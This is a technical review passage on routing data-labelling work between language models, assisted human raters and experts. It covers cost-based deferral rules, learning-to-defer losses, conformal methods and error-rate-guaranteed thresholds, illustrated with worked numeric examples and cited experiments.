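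The amount of this overlap in real annotation depends on the task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders and found that the two agreed much less on texts that divided the humans. The models also disagreed with each other more on those texts. The paper attributes much of this to ambiguity in the text or in the coding instructions, rather than to errors peculiar to the models.

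If every tier has a 50% chance of matching the reference label on a text like that, the rule picks the model's label, because the other tiers cost more and are no more likely to match. The extra money would be better spent on clearer instructions, or the team could mark the item as unresolved. Zellinger and Thomson's framework allows for unresolved items by assigning a price to "no answer".

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested the effect of such items with image classifiers. They gave random labels to the training images in up to 25 of the 100 classes in a standard photograph set. A confidence threshold wasted many of its deferrals by passing those images to a larger model that did equally badly on them. Rules trained to predict the gain from deferral learned to leave those images with the smaller model, and were more accurate over a wide range of deferral rates.

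Confidence routing can also send a specialist items outside its specialty. In another experiment by the same researchers, the second model had trained on all the dog photographs but only a few percent of the others. Confidence routing sent it pictures of other things, on which it did worse than the general model. Similarly, a lake ecologist who can settle a claim about algal blooms may be no help with one about tax law.

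Routing by confidence did about as well as the more elaborate rules when the second model was a good generalist. A plain threshold is therefore a reasonable starting point when one group of experts is reliable across the whole task. Assisted raters' accuracy probably varies more, so a team should measure their error rate at each level of model confidence before relying on a threshold.

### Partial automation when the model is better on average

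In 2019, when a common question was whether algorithms could replace doctors at reading medical images, Raghu and colleagues argued for routing on the difference between human and model error. They said that comparing average error rates only helps to choose between full automation and none. If doctors do better on an identifiable group of images, giving them that group and leaving the rest to the model works better than either option.

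Raghu and colleagues found that doctors were less likely than the algorithm to err on about 5% of their retinal photographs. They trained one small network to predict the algorithm's errors and another to predict disagreement among doctors, as a stand-in for the doctors' errors. They then ranked the photographs by predicted human error minus predicted model error and had the algorithm grade those at the top. This worked better than ranking by the algorithm's own uncertainty, which still beat full automation. Ranking by the true difference in error worked much better than either, but that difference isn't known in practice.

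They also considered a planner who minds an algorithm's mistakes more than a doctor's. Such a planner could still automate some photographs. The error predictors identified a group, 44% of the photographs, on which the algorithm made no mistakes, so automating that group would be safe however heavily the algorithm's errors counted. Using the algorithm's uncertainty alone identified an error-free group of 35%. On a second set of photographs with noisier labels, the trained predictors did no better than uncertainty alone at finding error-free groups.

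The argument is sound, but the reported improvement should be weighed against its cost. Raghu and colleagues held the total amount of human work fixed, so part of the gain comes from averaging several doctors' grades. Reducing the error rate from the algorithm's 4% to 3.5% avoids 50 errors in 10,000 photographs and takes at least 10,000 doctors' grades, or at least 200 per error avoided. Under the cost-minimising rule, this is worthwhile only if an error costs more than 200 grades. That may well be true for a disease that causes blindness, but it wouldn't be for most text annotation.

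### Routing on gain at Wayfair

The Differential Reasoning Router, which Lyu and colleagues described in August 2026, applies the same idea to the choice between a cheap model and a costlier one. From a product photograph and its description, a small network predicts the chance that each model setting will be right. The router switches reasoning on when

(chance right with reasoning) − (chance right without) > λ × (extra cost of reasoning)

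During training, λ rises when the router uses more reasoning than its budget allows and falls when it uses less. Before comparing the two settings, the router sends a photograph to a person if it predicts that both will fail, or if neither is likely enough to be right.

The test results show why difficulty is a poor guide to spending:

| Router's choice | Share of photographs | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Both wrong |
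|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 40.6% | 76.7% | 78.6% | 12.8% |
| Reasoning | 37.7% | 75.1% | 79.6% | 12.5% |
| Human review | 21.7% | 39.7% | 33.8% | 50.8% |

Reasoning made the model less accurate on the hardest photographs, so a router that gave harder items more computing would have produced fewer correct labels there.

The system is only slightly more accurate than simpler routing. Lyu and colleagues found that it reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for a router that uses the model's stated confidence. It also sent 1.7 percentage points more of the photographs to people, whose labels the evaluation counted as correct, and that alone could explain the difference. The clearer benefit is that it used about a quarter fewer reasoning tokens.

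Predicting which of two similar models will be right also proved difficult. Without human review, a perfect router between the two settings would have been right 79.1% of the time. The trained router was right 69.5% of the time, hardly better than the 69.3% from always using the reasoning setting. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from human review.

The decision to involve a person doesn't use the full gain, because the router never estimates whether the reviewer will be right. Both settings failed together only on the five subjective requirements, such as whether the product is the main focus of the picture, and never on the six objective ones, such as whether a person appears in it. Reviewers are also more likely to disagree on the subjective requirements.

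### When the middle tier drops out

An assisted rater is the best choice for an item only within a range of error costs. The bottom of the range is the price of each error avoided by moving from the model to a rater. The top is the price of each error avoided by moving on from the rater to an expert. For hard items in the worked example, the range is:

- from $0.499 / (45% − 40%) = about $10
- to $9.50 / (40% − 5%) = about $27

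Repeating this for the other groups gives the assignment at every error cost:

| Cost of an error | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $2.50 | Model | Model | Model |
| $2.50 to $10 | Model | Assisted rater | Model |
| $10 to $27 | Model | Assisted rater | Assisted rater |
| $27 to $136 | Model | Assisted rater | Expert |
| Over $136 | Model | Expert | Expert |

The rule sends no items to raters when errors are very cheap, because avoiding them isn't worth $0.50, or when errors are expensive, because experts are then worth their price on every item the model can't handle. At Zellinger and Thomson's error cost of $333, the example therefore uses only the model and experts. Labels cost $2.00 per item, and the error rate is 1.5%, the same as for experts alone, because the model matches the experts on easy items.

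Raters can also be too inaccurate to be worth using, however much an error costs. If they were wrong on 44% of hard items instead of 40%, each error they avoided would cost about $50, while an expert would avoid further errors for about $24 each. Anyone willing to pay $50 to avoid an error would then do better to send hard items straight to an expert.

A graph of accuracy against cost offers a simple way to check for this. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) studied a system with a small model, a large model and a human expert. They drew a straight line between the two models' results and checked whether combining the models gave a result above it. Sending items to one model or the other at random would give results on the line. On hard items in the example, a random mix of model and expert labels costing $0.50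 on average would be wrong 43% of the time, slightly worse than the raters' 40%. On medium items, the random mix would be wrong 29% of the time, much worse than the raters' 10%.

A weak middle tier does more harm when items have to pass through it. In a *cascade*, each item starts at the cheapest tier and moves up one tier at a time, and the team pays for every tier that tries to label it. In the example, paying for every tier adds only $0.50 to each hard item, or about 4% to the total labelling bill.

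The larger danger is stopping too early. Suppose raters were wrong on 46% of hard items. A router that looked only one step ahead would keep the model's label because a rater is worse than the model. The expected cost would be $18, although an expert would reduce it to $12. Dekoninck and colleagues' cascade avoids this by considering all the later tiers at each step.

Another remedy is to remove very uncertain items from the cascade early. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) gave each model a second, lower threshold. An item whose confidence falls below it skips the remaining models and gets no automatic answer, on the reasoning that large models tend to fail on the same items as small ones. Across six sets of questions, this cut the average cost by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, while the share of unanswered items rose by 4.1%. With a penalty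 for unanswered items included, the overall improvement was only 2.2%, and some combinations of models did worse than before.

The cheapest tier can also be unnecessary. Zellinger and Thomson tested cascades from a small language model to a large one on difficult mathematics questions. If waiting time didn't matter, using the large model for everything was generally better once an error cost more than $0.10. Similarly, in the worked example, where an error costs $40, replacing the first tier's $0.001-per-item model with one that costs $0.05 per item saves money if the new model makes at least 13 fewer errors in 10,000 items.

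One exception was a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, which was less accurate on its own than a smaller Llama model but better at detecting its own mistakes. This cascade beat the large model for most combinations of error cost and waiting time, even with errors priced at up to $10,000.

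## Learning when to defer from data

The cost-minimising rule needs each tier's chance of being wrong on each item, which nobody knows in advance. Learning to defer uses past items to estimate who should label a new one. For these past items, the team has both the reference label and the answers of the people it might defer to.

### One extra output for each labeller

An ordinary classifier for fact-checking has two outputs, "accurate" and "inaccurate", and picks the one with the higher score. Mozannar and Sontag add a third output, "defer". If "defer" has the highest score, the item goes to the expert. The classifier then has to learn both the task and the expert's strengths and weaknesses.

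The quantity to minimise is the *deferral loss*, which charges the system for the errors of whichever labeller it used:

deferral loss = [model keeps the item and is wrong] + [model defers and the expert is wrong]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, so the average over all items is the error rate of the whole system.

The usual training methods can't minimise the deferral loss directly. They adjust a neural network in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the deferral loss only counts errors, a small adjustment usually leaves it unchanged and occasionally makes it jump, so it doesn't show which direction to adjust in. Researchers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the real one.

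### The surrogate loss, term by term

The classifier first converts its scores into positive shares that add up to 1. For one item, Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate is:

surrogate loss = −log(share of the correct label) − [expert is right] × log(share of "defer")

The negative logarithm of a share is 0 when the share is 1 and grows as the share shrinks. The first term is the standard loss for training a classifier, and it rewards a large share for the correct label on every item. The second term rewards a large share for "defer", but only on items the expert labelled correctly. On items the expert got wrong, only the first term remains, and raising the correct label's share lowers the share for "defer".

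Suppose that, among sentences of a certain kind, 70% are accurate, and the expert is right about 90% of them. Over many such sentences, "accurate" gets a total weight of 0.7, "inaccurate" 0.3 and "defer" 0.9. The loss is lowest when the shares are in the same proportions, which gives 37%, 16% and 47%. "Defer" has the largest share, so these sentences go to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising the surrogate leads to this rule in general:

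defer when (expert's chance of being right) ≥ (probability of the model's top label)

This is the earlier rule for choosing between two labellers, with the extra price set to zero, so it defers even for a tiny gain in accuracy.

### Several labellers with different prices

Mozannar and Sontag also give a version of the loss for arbitrary costs, which extends to several labellers if each has its own output. Each output's weight is the highest cost on that item minus the output's own cost. The loss is the sum, over all outputs, of the weight times the negative logarithm of the output's share.

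Take the prices from the worked example, with $0.50 for a rater, $10 for an expert and $40 for an error. The model's own price is too small to matter. For a false sentence that the rater marks accurate and the expert marks inaccurate, the weights are:

| Output | Cost on this sentence | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "Accurate" | $40.00 | 0.50 |
| "Inaccurate" | $0.00 | 40.50 |
| Defer to the rater | $40.50 | 0 |
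| Defer to the expert | $10.00 | 30.50 |

Training on this sentence pushes the classifier strongly towards the correct label and almost as strongly towards the expert. Over many similar sentences, the output with the lowest average cost gets the largest share, so the trained router follows the cost-minimising rule and sends the hard sentences in the example to the expert.

Mao and colleagues (2023) derived a family of surrogates for several experts and proved a limit on how far a router's deferral loss can be from the best achievable, given how well training has minimised the surrogate. For the common logistic loss, this limit is proportional to the number of experts plus one, so the guarantee weakens with each added expert.

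### What the guarantees promise

A surrogate loss is *consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the deferral loss. Mozannar and Sontag proposed the first consistent surrogate for learning to defer.

In practice, training chooses from a limited set of functions, such as linear models or networks of a certain size. Mozannar and Sontag describe a task with two groups of items where this limit matters. The expert labels the larger group perfectly. A straight line can separate the labels in the smaller group, but no straight line works for both groups at once. A linear model trained on everything therefore does badly on both. The system does much better if the model learns only the smaller group and defers the rest to the expert.

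*Realizable consistency* guarantees that if the limited set contains a combination of model and router that makes no errors, minimising the surrogate within that set will find one.

Mozannar and Sontag's loss lacks this property, and their simulations show the effect. They generated 200 data sets with two groups of items and compared their method with two separately trained models, one to predict the label and one to predict whether the expert is right. Their method was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average, but only when they dropped the first term of the loss on items the expert gets right, so that the model was not trained to label them. With that term at full or half weight on those items, their method did no better than the separate models.

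In 2024, researchers found a loss with both kinds of consistency for a single expert, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended it to several. With one expert, when the expert and the correct label are both good choices, the 2020 loss is lowest if each has half the share, so training pushes the classifier to split its share evenly between them. The newer loss depends only on their combined share, so the classifier can settle on either. When the expert is wrong, the newer loss depends only on the correct label's share. The 2025 paper also proves both kinds of consistency for routers added to a fixed model, with some extra assumptions when there are more than two labellers.

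These results have limited practical value. They describe perfect minimisation with unlimited data, and realizable consistency also assumes that an error-free system exists, which is unlikely when people disagree about the reference labels. The new losses for several experts also level off at a maximum, so they can't be convex (bowl-shaped), and training may get stuck before reaching the minimum.

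### Training the router with the model or after it

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the router together, which theorists call one-stage training. This lets the model concentrate on items the expert finds difficult. It also makes better use of scarce data, because one network learns both tasks. In a test with small photographs and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten categories, one-stage training on 2,000 images gave 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separately trained models. With the full set of images, the advantage averaged only about 1 point across simulated experts who knew different numbers of categories.

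Two-stage training leaves the model unchanged and trains only a router. This is the usual choice with a large language model, because retraining one is expensive and customers of a commercial model often can't do it. Skipping the retraining probably loses little in this case, since Mozannar and Sontag expect the benefit of specialising to be greatest when the model or its training data is small.

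The team first runs the fixed model on a sample of items with reference labels and collects the other tiers' answers on the same items. It then trains a small network to predict which tier to use. Jitkrittum and colleagues give a simple setup for two labellers, the model and a second labeller. The training target is 1 if only the second labeller was right, −1 if only the model was right, and 0 if both were right or both wrong. The network learns to predict the average of this target, which is the gain in accuracy from deferring. The router defers when the predicted gain exceeds the price of deferring.

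The network needs a description of each item as input. At Wayfair, Lyu and colleagues used an existing encoder to turn the photograph and the product text into lists of numbers, and multiplied the two lists together so that the router could detect a mismatch between picture and text. They computed these numbers once and stored them, which made the router fast. The router predicted whether each model setting would get the whole photograph right and whether that setting would agree with people on each requirement.

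A router can also use the model's reasoning as its input. *Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies this to models that judge whether a generated image matches its prompt. The judge writes out its reasoning before giving a label, and the router reads it step by step to find the earliest point at which a person should take over. A late handover wastes computation, but if the person takes over too early, human effort is wasted on items the judge would have got right. A second model scores how likely the judge and a person are to disagree, so the router can reserve a fixed human budget for the highest-scoring items. The paper reports that this method is consistently more accurate than several others at the same human budget.

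The saving in computation is likely to be small. Even the most expensive commercial model in Ibrahim and Zaki's study cost less than a cent per label, so stopping it halfway saves less than half a cent on an item that then needs a person. Choosing items better is worth more, if the reasoning shows signs of trouble that the final confidence score misses. However, a person may disagree with the judge because the person is wrong, so scoring disagreement works best when the human labels are reliable.

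### Paying for the training answers

To learn where each labeller is weak, the router needs that person's answers on many items, including easy ones that a working system would never send them. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) reports that earlier methods used between 700 and 179,200 labelled items for training, often several thousand.

At the worked example's prices, one rater's answer and one expert's answer to the same item together cost $10.50. Collecting both for 700 items would cost $7,350, more than the roughly $5,800 it costs to label all 10,000 sentences with the ideal router. A training set of 5,000 items would cost $52,500, but that would add only about 9% to the bill for labeling a million sentences. Learned routers therefore suit large or continuing projects much better than a single batch of 10,000 items.

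One way to save money on training data is to collect human answers for only some items and predict the rest. Mozannar and Sontag had 50,000 photographs with correct labels but no human answers, and 5,000 with both. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when a typical crowd worker would be wrong, and used its predictions to fill in the missing answers. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for separately trained models. But it sent 48% of the test images to people, while the separate models sent 21%. It used about 23 extra human labels for each error it avoided, because its training did not penalize deferring.

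In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) instead ask fewer people about each training item. Their algorithm keeps a pool of candidate routers that have done well so far. For each item, it picks one labeller at random and checks how much the candidates differ on whether to use that labeller. It is likely to request the labeller's answer if they differ a lot, but usually skips it if they nearly agree, because the answer would then add little information. Each requested answer gets a weight equal to one divided by its chance of being requested, so an answer with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. This weighting keeps the estimated losses right on average, even though the algorithm skips most answers.

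On ten public data sets, the method was about as accurate as one that asks every labeller about every item. It needed 35% to 40% as many answers on tasks with two categories and less than 30% on tasks with more. Much of this saving comes from asking at most one labeller per item. The experiments had one labeller per category, so with two categories that limit alone cuts the answers to 50%. The rest of the saving comes from asking no labeller about some items. The labellers were simulated, and each was always right on one category and guessed on the others, which makes their strengths unusually easy to learn. The method also assumes that every item already has a reference label, so the team still has to pay for those labels.

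### Choosing a person without training a router

Bary and colleagues avoid training and instead use *conformal prediction*, which turns the model's scores into a set of plausible labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. If the set has only one label, the system keeps it. If it has several, the system sends the item to the person with the best record of telling those labels apart. For a picture that might be a cat or a dog, the system judges each person only on past pictures of cats and dogs that they labelled as one or the other, so someone who often confuses trucks with cars can still be the best choice.

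They tested this on photographs that real people had labelled. The best version was 99.57% accurate, compared with 92.39% for the model alone and 98.95% for picking the most accurate available person for every photograph. It still sent about 5,645 of the 9,000 test images (63%) to people. The paper says that the method cuts expert workload "by up to a factor of 11", but that counts images per person asked, and most of the reduction comes from spreading the work over more people. With the same conformal sets, choosing whoever was most accurate overall gave 99.03%, so matching people to the plausible labels added about half a percentage point.

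The method doesn't need a trained router, but it does need existing labels from each person. In the study, each person had labelled 200 images, about 20 per category. With about 15 or fewer per category, the system did worse than the most accurate person. Bary and colleagues didn't compare the method with a learned router, so it is unknown which is more accurate.

It also offers little for yes-or-no tasks such as fact-checking. With only two labels, an uncertain set contains both, so the method picks whoever is most accurate overall. It can't take a sentence's subject into account, so the lake ecologist would get tax claims too. As Bary and colleagues acknowledge, the method assumes that a person is equally good on all items with the same label. A trained router can learn finer distinctions.

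### Where a learned router beats a threshold

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain confidence threshold with several learned routers on everyday photographs and medical images. A small image model could defer to a second, usually larger model that stood in for the expert. On clean data, all the methods performed about equally well, so training a router would have brought no benefit.

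The methods performed differently once the data became uneven. Like Jitkrittum and colleagues, Soen and colleagues tried random training labels and specialist experts, and also made some categories rare. Their own router, which learns to distinguish items the model handles well from items the expert handles well, came first or second in these tests and consistently beat the threshold.

Other learned routers were less dependable. With a specialist expert on images of skin conditions, both the threshold and a router trained with a two-stage surrogate loss did extremely badly. The router that predicts the 1, 0 or −1 target did very well on that test, though its results varied a lot between runs. It failed badly with a specialist on tissue images, and Soen and colleagues suspect it fitted its training sample too closely. A team should therefore test a learned router against a plain threshold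 on items that weren't used to train the router or set the threshold.

Knowing exactly how accurate an expert is may improve a router only slightly. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a moderator who was less accurate on tweets in African-American English and trained routers on 24,783 tweets. Their method was 92.9% accurate, and the separately trained models were 92.4% accurate. A router given the moderator's exact accuracy on each dialect reached 93.2%.

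The same experiment shows that a router can increase unfairness while raising accuracy. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets 23 percentage points more often when they were in African-American English. For a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on both dialects, the gap was 3 points. When the separately trained models divided the work between the classifier and this moderator, the gap rose to 45 points. Overall accuracy doesn't measure this gap, so moderation teams should also check each group's error rates after routing.

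### When experts or items change

A learned router reflects how particular people performed when its training data was collected, so it goes out of date if experienced raters leave or new ones improve with practice. The team must then pay for new answers and retrain it. Some newer methods train the router on many different experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a small sample of answers. Bary and colleagues object that these methods still need a lot of initial training. Their own method can add a person as soon as that person has a record.

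Replacing the model is usually cheaper than replacing people. The old human answers remain valid, so the team can run the new model on the same training items and retrain the router. Answers from assisted raters who saw the old model's output are an exception, because a different model might have led them to answer differently.

A change in the items can harm both kinds of router. A model's confidence may be misplaced on unfamiliar material, and a learned router may also lack training data on how people perform on it. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reduces the risk from such changes by training a router to perform well across a range of possible item mixes, not just the mix in its training data. When the items changed, this router had better accuracy for its cost than other routers. But it chooses between a model's reasoning and non-reasoning modes, and the paper does not show the same benefit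 for deferral to people.

A router can also keep learning during the work. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a router that starts with a fixed language model and learns how accurate the model is at each level of stated confidence, using people's delayed answers to deferred items. This needs no separate training set. However, if the router stops deferring items for which the model states 95% confidence, it gets no more evidence about them and can't detect whether the model starts to fail on them.

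The method in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) also learns during the work, and it corrects the expert's answers before using them. One example is a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Its raw forecasts look too inaccurate to be worth requesting, but subtracting the usual excess makes them useful. The same correction could apply to a rater who scores every chatbot answer a point too high.

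The system sets a correction formula before it requests an answer, applies the formula to that answer, and improves the formula when the true value arrives. Early corrections are poor and can make a good expert look useless, so the system allows for this and keeps requesting answers that might become useful as the formula improves.

On one artificial and three weather-related data streams, this reduced the sum of prediction error and fees by 2% to 7% compared with the best of seven methods that use answers unchanged. Most of the improvement seems to come from the corrections, because a simpler router with the same correction method did equally well on three of the four streams. When Montreuil and colleagues raised the fee on one stream to 50 times the original, the share of items for which the system bought an answer fell from 96% to 0.1%.

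All the experts in these tests were models or simulated sensors. The system learned the true value every time, even when it hadn't consulted an expert. That is normal for temperatures, which can be measured the next day, but a system that routes items for labeling doesn't normally learn the true labels of the items it doesn't defer.

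## Choosing thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A team can use a calibration set to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate under a limit. But the error rate in the sample may be lower than the true rate by chance. If the limit is 2% and the team picks the threshold at which exactly 2% of the sample is wrong, the true error rate will be above 2% about half the time. Several recent methods add a safety margin and come with a proof of how often it is enough.

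### Probably approximately correct labelling

In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic aim for a finished collection in which, with a chosen probability such as 95%, at most a chosen share of labels, such as 2%, are wrong. The collection mixes model labels with expert labels, and the method counts every expert label as right. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample from the collection and have experts label it.
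2. For each possible threshold, count the sampled items that the model would keep and has labelled wrongly. Divide by the size of the whole sample.
3. Add a margin to get an *upper confidence bound*, a figure that falls below the true error rate in at most 5% of samples.
4. Start at the strictest threshold and move down until the bound first exceeds the limit.
5. Keep the model's labels above that point and send everything else to experts.

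The simplest margin treats the sampling error as a bell curve. If a share p of m sampled items is wrong, then

bound = p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / m)

where 1.645 is the factor for 95% confidence. Suppose a team samples 1,000 of its 10,000 chatbot sentences and sets a limit of 2%. With invented counts, four of the thresholds might look like this:

| Threshold | Sampled items kept | Wrong labels among them | Bound | Result |
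|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 1.3% | Pass |
| 0.92 | 480 | 12 | 1.8% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 530 | 16 | 2.3% | Fail |
| 0.80 | 700 | 38 | 4.8% | Fail |

The method checks every score in the collection, so it would stop between 0.92 and 0.90, at the fourteenth sampled error, where the bound reaches 2.01%. If the team uses 0.92 as the threshold, about 4,800 sentences are above it. Experts label the other 5,200, and they have already labelled 480 of the 4,800 for the sample.

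The 2% limit applies to the whole collection and allows 200 wrong labels. All of them would be among the 4,800 sentences above the threshold, so the error rate there could be as high as 4.2%.

### Why one valid bound is enough

The method computes thousands of bounds, and each has up to a 5% chance of being too low. The usual remedy is a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% among all the bounds and so widens every margin. Candès and colleagues show that their method doesn't need this correction.

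Lowering the threshold replaces expert labels, which count as right, with model labels, some of which are wrong. The true error rate therefore never falls as the threshold is lowered, and there is one threshold at which it first exceeds 2%. The method starts at the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure, so it can choose a threshold with an error rate above 2% only if the bound at that one threshold is too low. This happens in at most 5% of samples, regardless of errors in the other bounds.

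This argument assumes nothing about the model or its confidence scores, because the collection is fixed and only the sample is random. If the scores are useless, the guarantee still holds, but experts have to label nearly everything.

### Savings on text, images and proteins

Candès and colleagues tested the method with a 5% error limit and 95% confidence, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. GPT-4o labelled the texts and stated its confidence. An older image classifier labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset, and from a newer version of that dataset. The last column gives the error rate that only 5% of runs exceeded.

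| Task | Model's error alone | Expert labels saved | Error in all but 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet v2 | 35.3% | 39.1% | 4.7% |

GPT-4o was more accurate on misinformation than the classifier was on ImageNet, but it saved less than a third as many expert labels, probably because its stated confidence separated right labels from wrong ones poorly.

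A fixed rule of keeping every label with more than 90% confidence gave error rates of 10.1% on global warming and 7.1% on misinformation, both over the limit. On the photographs, the rule stayed under 5% and saved more labels than the guaranteed method because it needed no sample. But without a sample, a team can't tell whether the rule's error rate is within the limit.

The method also works when errors vary in size. In a test on protein structures, the model was AlphaFold and the "expert label" was a structure measured by experiment. Two experimental structures of the same protein typically differ by about 0.36 in mean squared deviation. Holding the average error to roughly that level saved 20% of the experiments, and allowing an average of 1.0 saved 34%. Using AlphaFold's predictions for every protein gave an average error of 3.58.

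Better scores increase the savings. On political bias, correcting the confidence separately for five groups of news sources raised the saving from 13.7% to 16.7%. A trained router that chose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article and learned a new uncertainty score saved 42%, compared with 14% and 8% for the two models on their own.

The text and image results in the table use a margin that is valid for any sample size. The simpler bell-curve margin saved 2 to 4 percentage points more on the texts, but raised the error rate in the last column to between 5.2% and 5.9%. An exact bound can be calculated from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of errors in a random sample. In the example with 1,000 sentences, 12 errors give a bound of 1.9% and still pass, but 13 fail. The exact bound is only slightly stricter here than the bell-curve approximation, so there is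 no good reason to use the approximation.

### Limits on the error among kept items

A team that will use the model's labels without the expert ones, for example to train another model, needs an error limit on those labels alone, not just on the whole collection. "Trust or Escalate", the paper by Jung and colleagues on comparing AI outputs, guarantees that, with a chosen probability, the model agrees with the human majority on at least a chosen share of the comparisons it decides.

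The bound now uses only the sampled items that the model would keep. In the example, 12 errors among 480 kept items give an exact bound of about 4.0%, so a threshold of 0.92 would fail a 2% limit on kept items. Even with no errors, the sample must contain at least 149 kept items to show with 95% confidence that their error rate is at most 2%.

The error rate among kept items usually rises as the threshold falls, but it can drop if the extra items happen to be easy. Jung and colleagues call this relationship "near-monotonic", but their guarantee doesn't require the error rate to rise steadily. They use *fixed-sequence testing*, which sets the order of the tests in advance, here from the strictest threshold to the most lenient, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, and that single test has a known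 chance of error. An uneven error rate can only make the procedure stop early and keep fewer items than it safely could.

The same method works for a cascade of models. Jung and colleagues calibrate each model on the items that earlier models passed on, and they divide the allowed chance of failure equally among the models. They tested three models, now old, on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and a 10% allowed chance of failure. The cascade met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs and decided 55.7% of the pairs. When they chose a threshold for GPT-4-turbo from the sample's average error, with no margin, it decided 57.7% of the pairs but met the target in only 47.5% of runs.

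When there are more than two answers to choose from, higher confidence may no longer mean higher agreement. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) restores that relationship in two steps. Its method first builds a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people prefer, then picks one answer from it or abstains.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, control the average error among kept labels by comparing each new label with those the model got wrong in the calibration set. They give each new label a *p-value*, which is roughly the share of those wrong labels that had higher confidence. A small p-value means that wrong labels rarely have such high confidence.

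Suppose the model was wrong on 100 of 1,000 calibration items. About 900 of its next 9,000 labels should then be wrong. Accepting every label with a p-value up to 0.2 should include about 20% of the wrong ones, or 180. If 6,000 labels meet that cutoff, the estimated error rate is 180 / 6,000 = 3%. The method accepts as many labels as it can while keeping this estimate within the limit.

With an error limit of 10%, the method let the open model Qwen3-32B keep 72% of its answers on a broad knowledge test, with an average error of 10.0%. But the guarantee applies to the average over many runs, and most teams label a collection only once. With 1,000 calibration items, 48% of runs had an error rate above 10%, though nine in ten runs stayed below 11.4%. With 10 calibration items, one run in ten had an error rate above 21%.

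Huang and colleagues also ran probably approximately correct labelling on ImageNet with a 10% limit on the overall error rate. In one setting, 12.9% of the kept labels were wrong. That method's guarantee allows this because the expert labels lower the overall rate. A team should therefore decide how it will use the labels before choosing a method.

### Two thresholds and three tiers

HyPAC, which Zeng and colleagues published in February 2026, extends the guarantee to three tiers: a cheap model, a reasoning model and people. The error limit applies to the combined labels from all three tiers, and HyPAC treats human labels as correct.

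The method runs both models on a calibration set, and people label a random share of it, 90% in the experiments. Each human-labelled item gets extra weight to make up for the items without human labels. For every pair of thresholds on a grid, the method computes an upper bound on the whole system's error rate. It then picks the cheapest pair whose bound is within the limit.

Zeng and colleagues tested HyPAC with a 5% error limit on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, logic puzzles and programming. With token probabilities as the score, the average error was between 3.3% and 4.5%. Savings ranged from 46% to 86%, counting a human label as 32,768 model tokens. The extra tier helped most on programming, where the best system with one model and people saved 75%. It hardly helped on general knowledge, where savings were 49.4% with the extra tier and 49.0% without it.

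These averages don't show how often a single run exceeded the limit. On one set of mathematics problems, the average error was 4.0% with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so a fair number of runs must have had measured errors above 5%. Some of that spread comes from testing on only 200 problems. The main experiments also used the bell-curve margin, and Zeng and colleagues found that the 95th-percentile error rate across runs was sometimes above the limit with that margin.

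Stated confidence was less reliable than token probabilities, even though Zeng and colleagues averaged it over ten attempts. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the average errors were similar, at 4.4% with stated confidence and 4.2% with token probabilities. But the standard deviations were 8.3 and 1.3 points, so some runs with stated confidence must have been far over the limit. On programming, stated confidence saved an average of 71% (±35 points), while token probabilities saved 86% (±5 points).

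Zeng and colleagues also tested a heuristic based on CoAnnotating, a 2023 method for dividing annotation between people and language models. Their version picks the cheapest pair of thresholds whose average error on the calibration set is within 5%. Its error on new items exceeded 5% in all three benchmarks they report. Setting thresholds this way repeats the mistake of choosing a threshold at which exactly 2% of the sample is wrong, and searching many pairs makes it worse by favouring pairs whose calibration error is low by chance. The result counts more against omitting the margin than against CoAnnotating itself.

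### When raters are worse than the model on easy items

HyPAC's proof assumes that the middle tier is at least as accurate as the cheap model at every level of uncertainty, so moving items to a more expensive tier never raises the error. The assumption is questionable even for reasoning models, since reasoning made the model at Wayfair less accurate on the hardest photographs.

The assumption fails in the worked example with three prices, because assisted raters are wrong on 4% of the easy sentences and the model is wrong on 1%. Moving all 8,000 easy sentences from the model to raters raises the number of errors from 80 to 320 and costs more. The bound is still valid for any one pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the proof doesn't cover such a system, so it can't justify testing many pairs without a correction.

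That argument has a gap even when the middle tier is better, because HyPAC's proof starts from the most lenient pair of thresholds and stops at the first pass. Every unsafe pair therefore has a separate chance of passing by luck. Candès and colleagues' method instead starts from the strict end and stops at the first failure.

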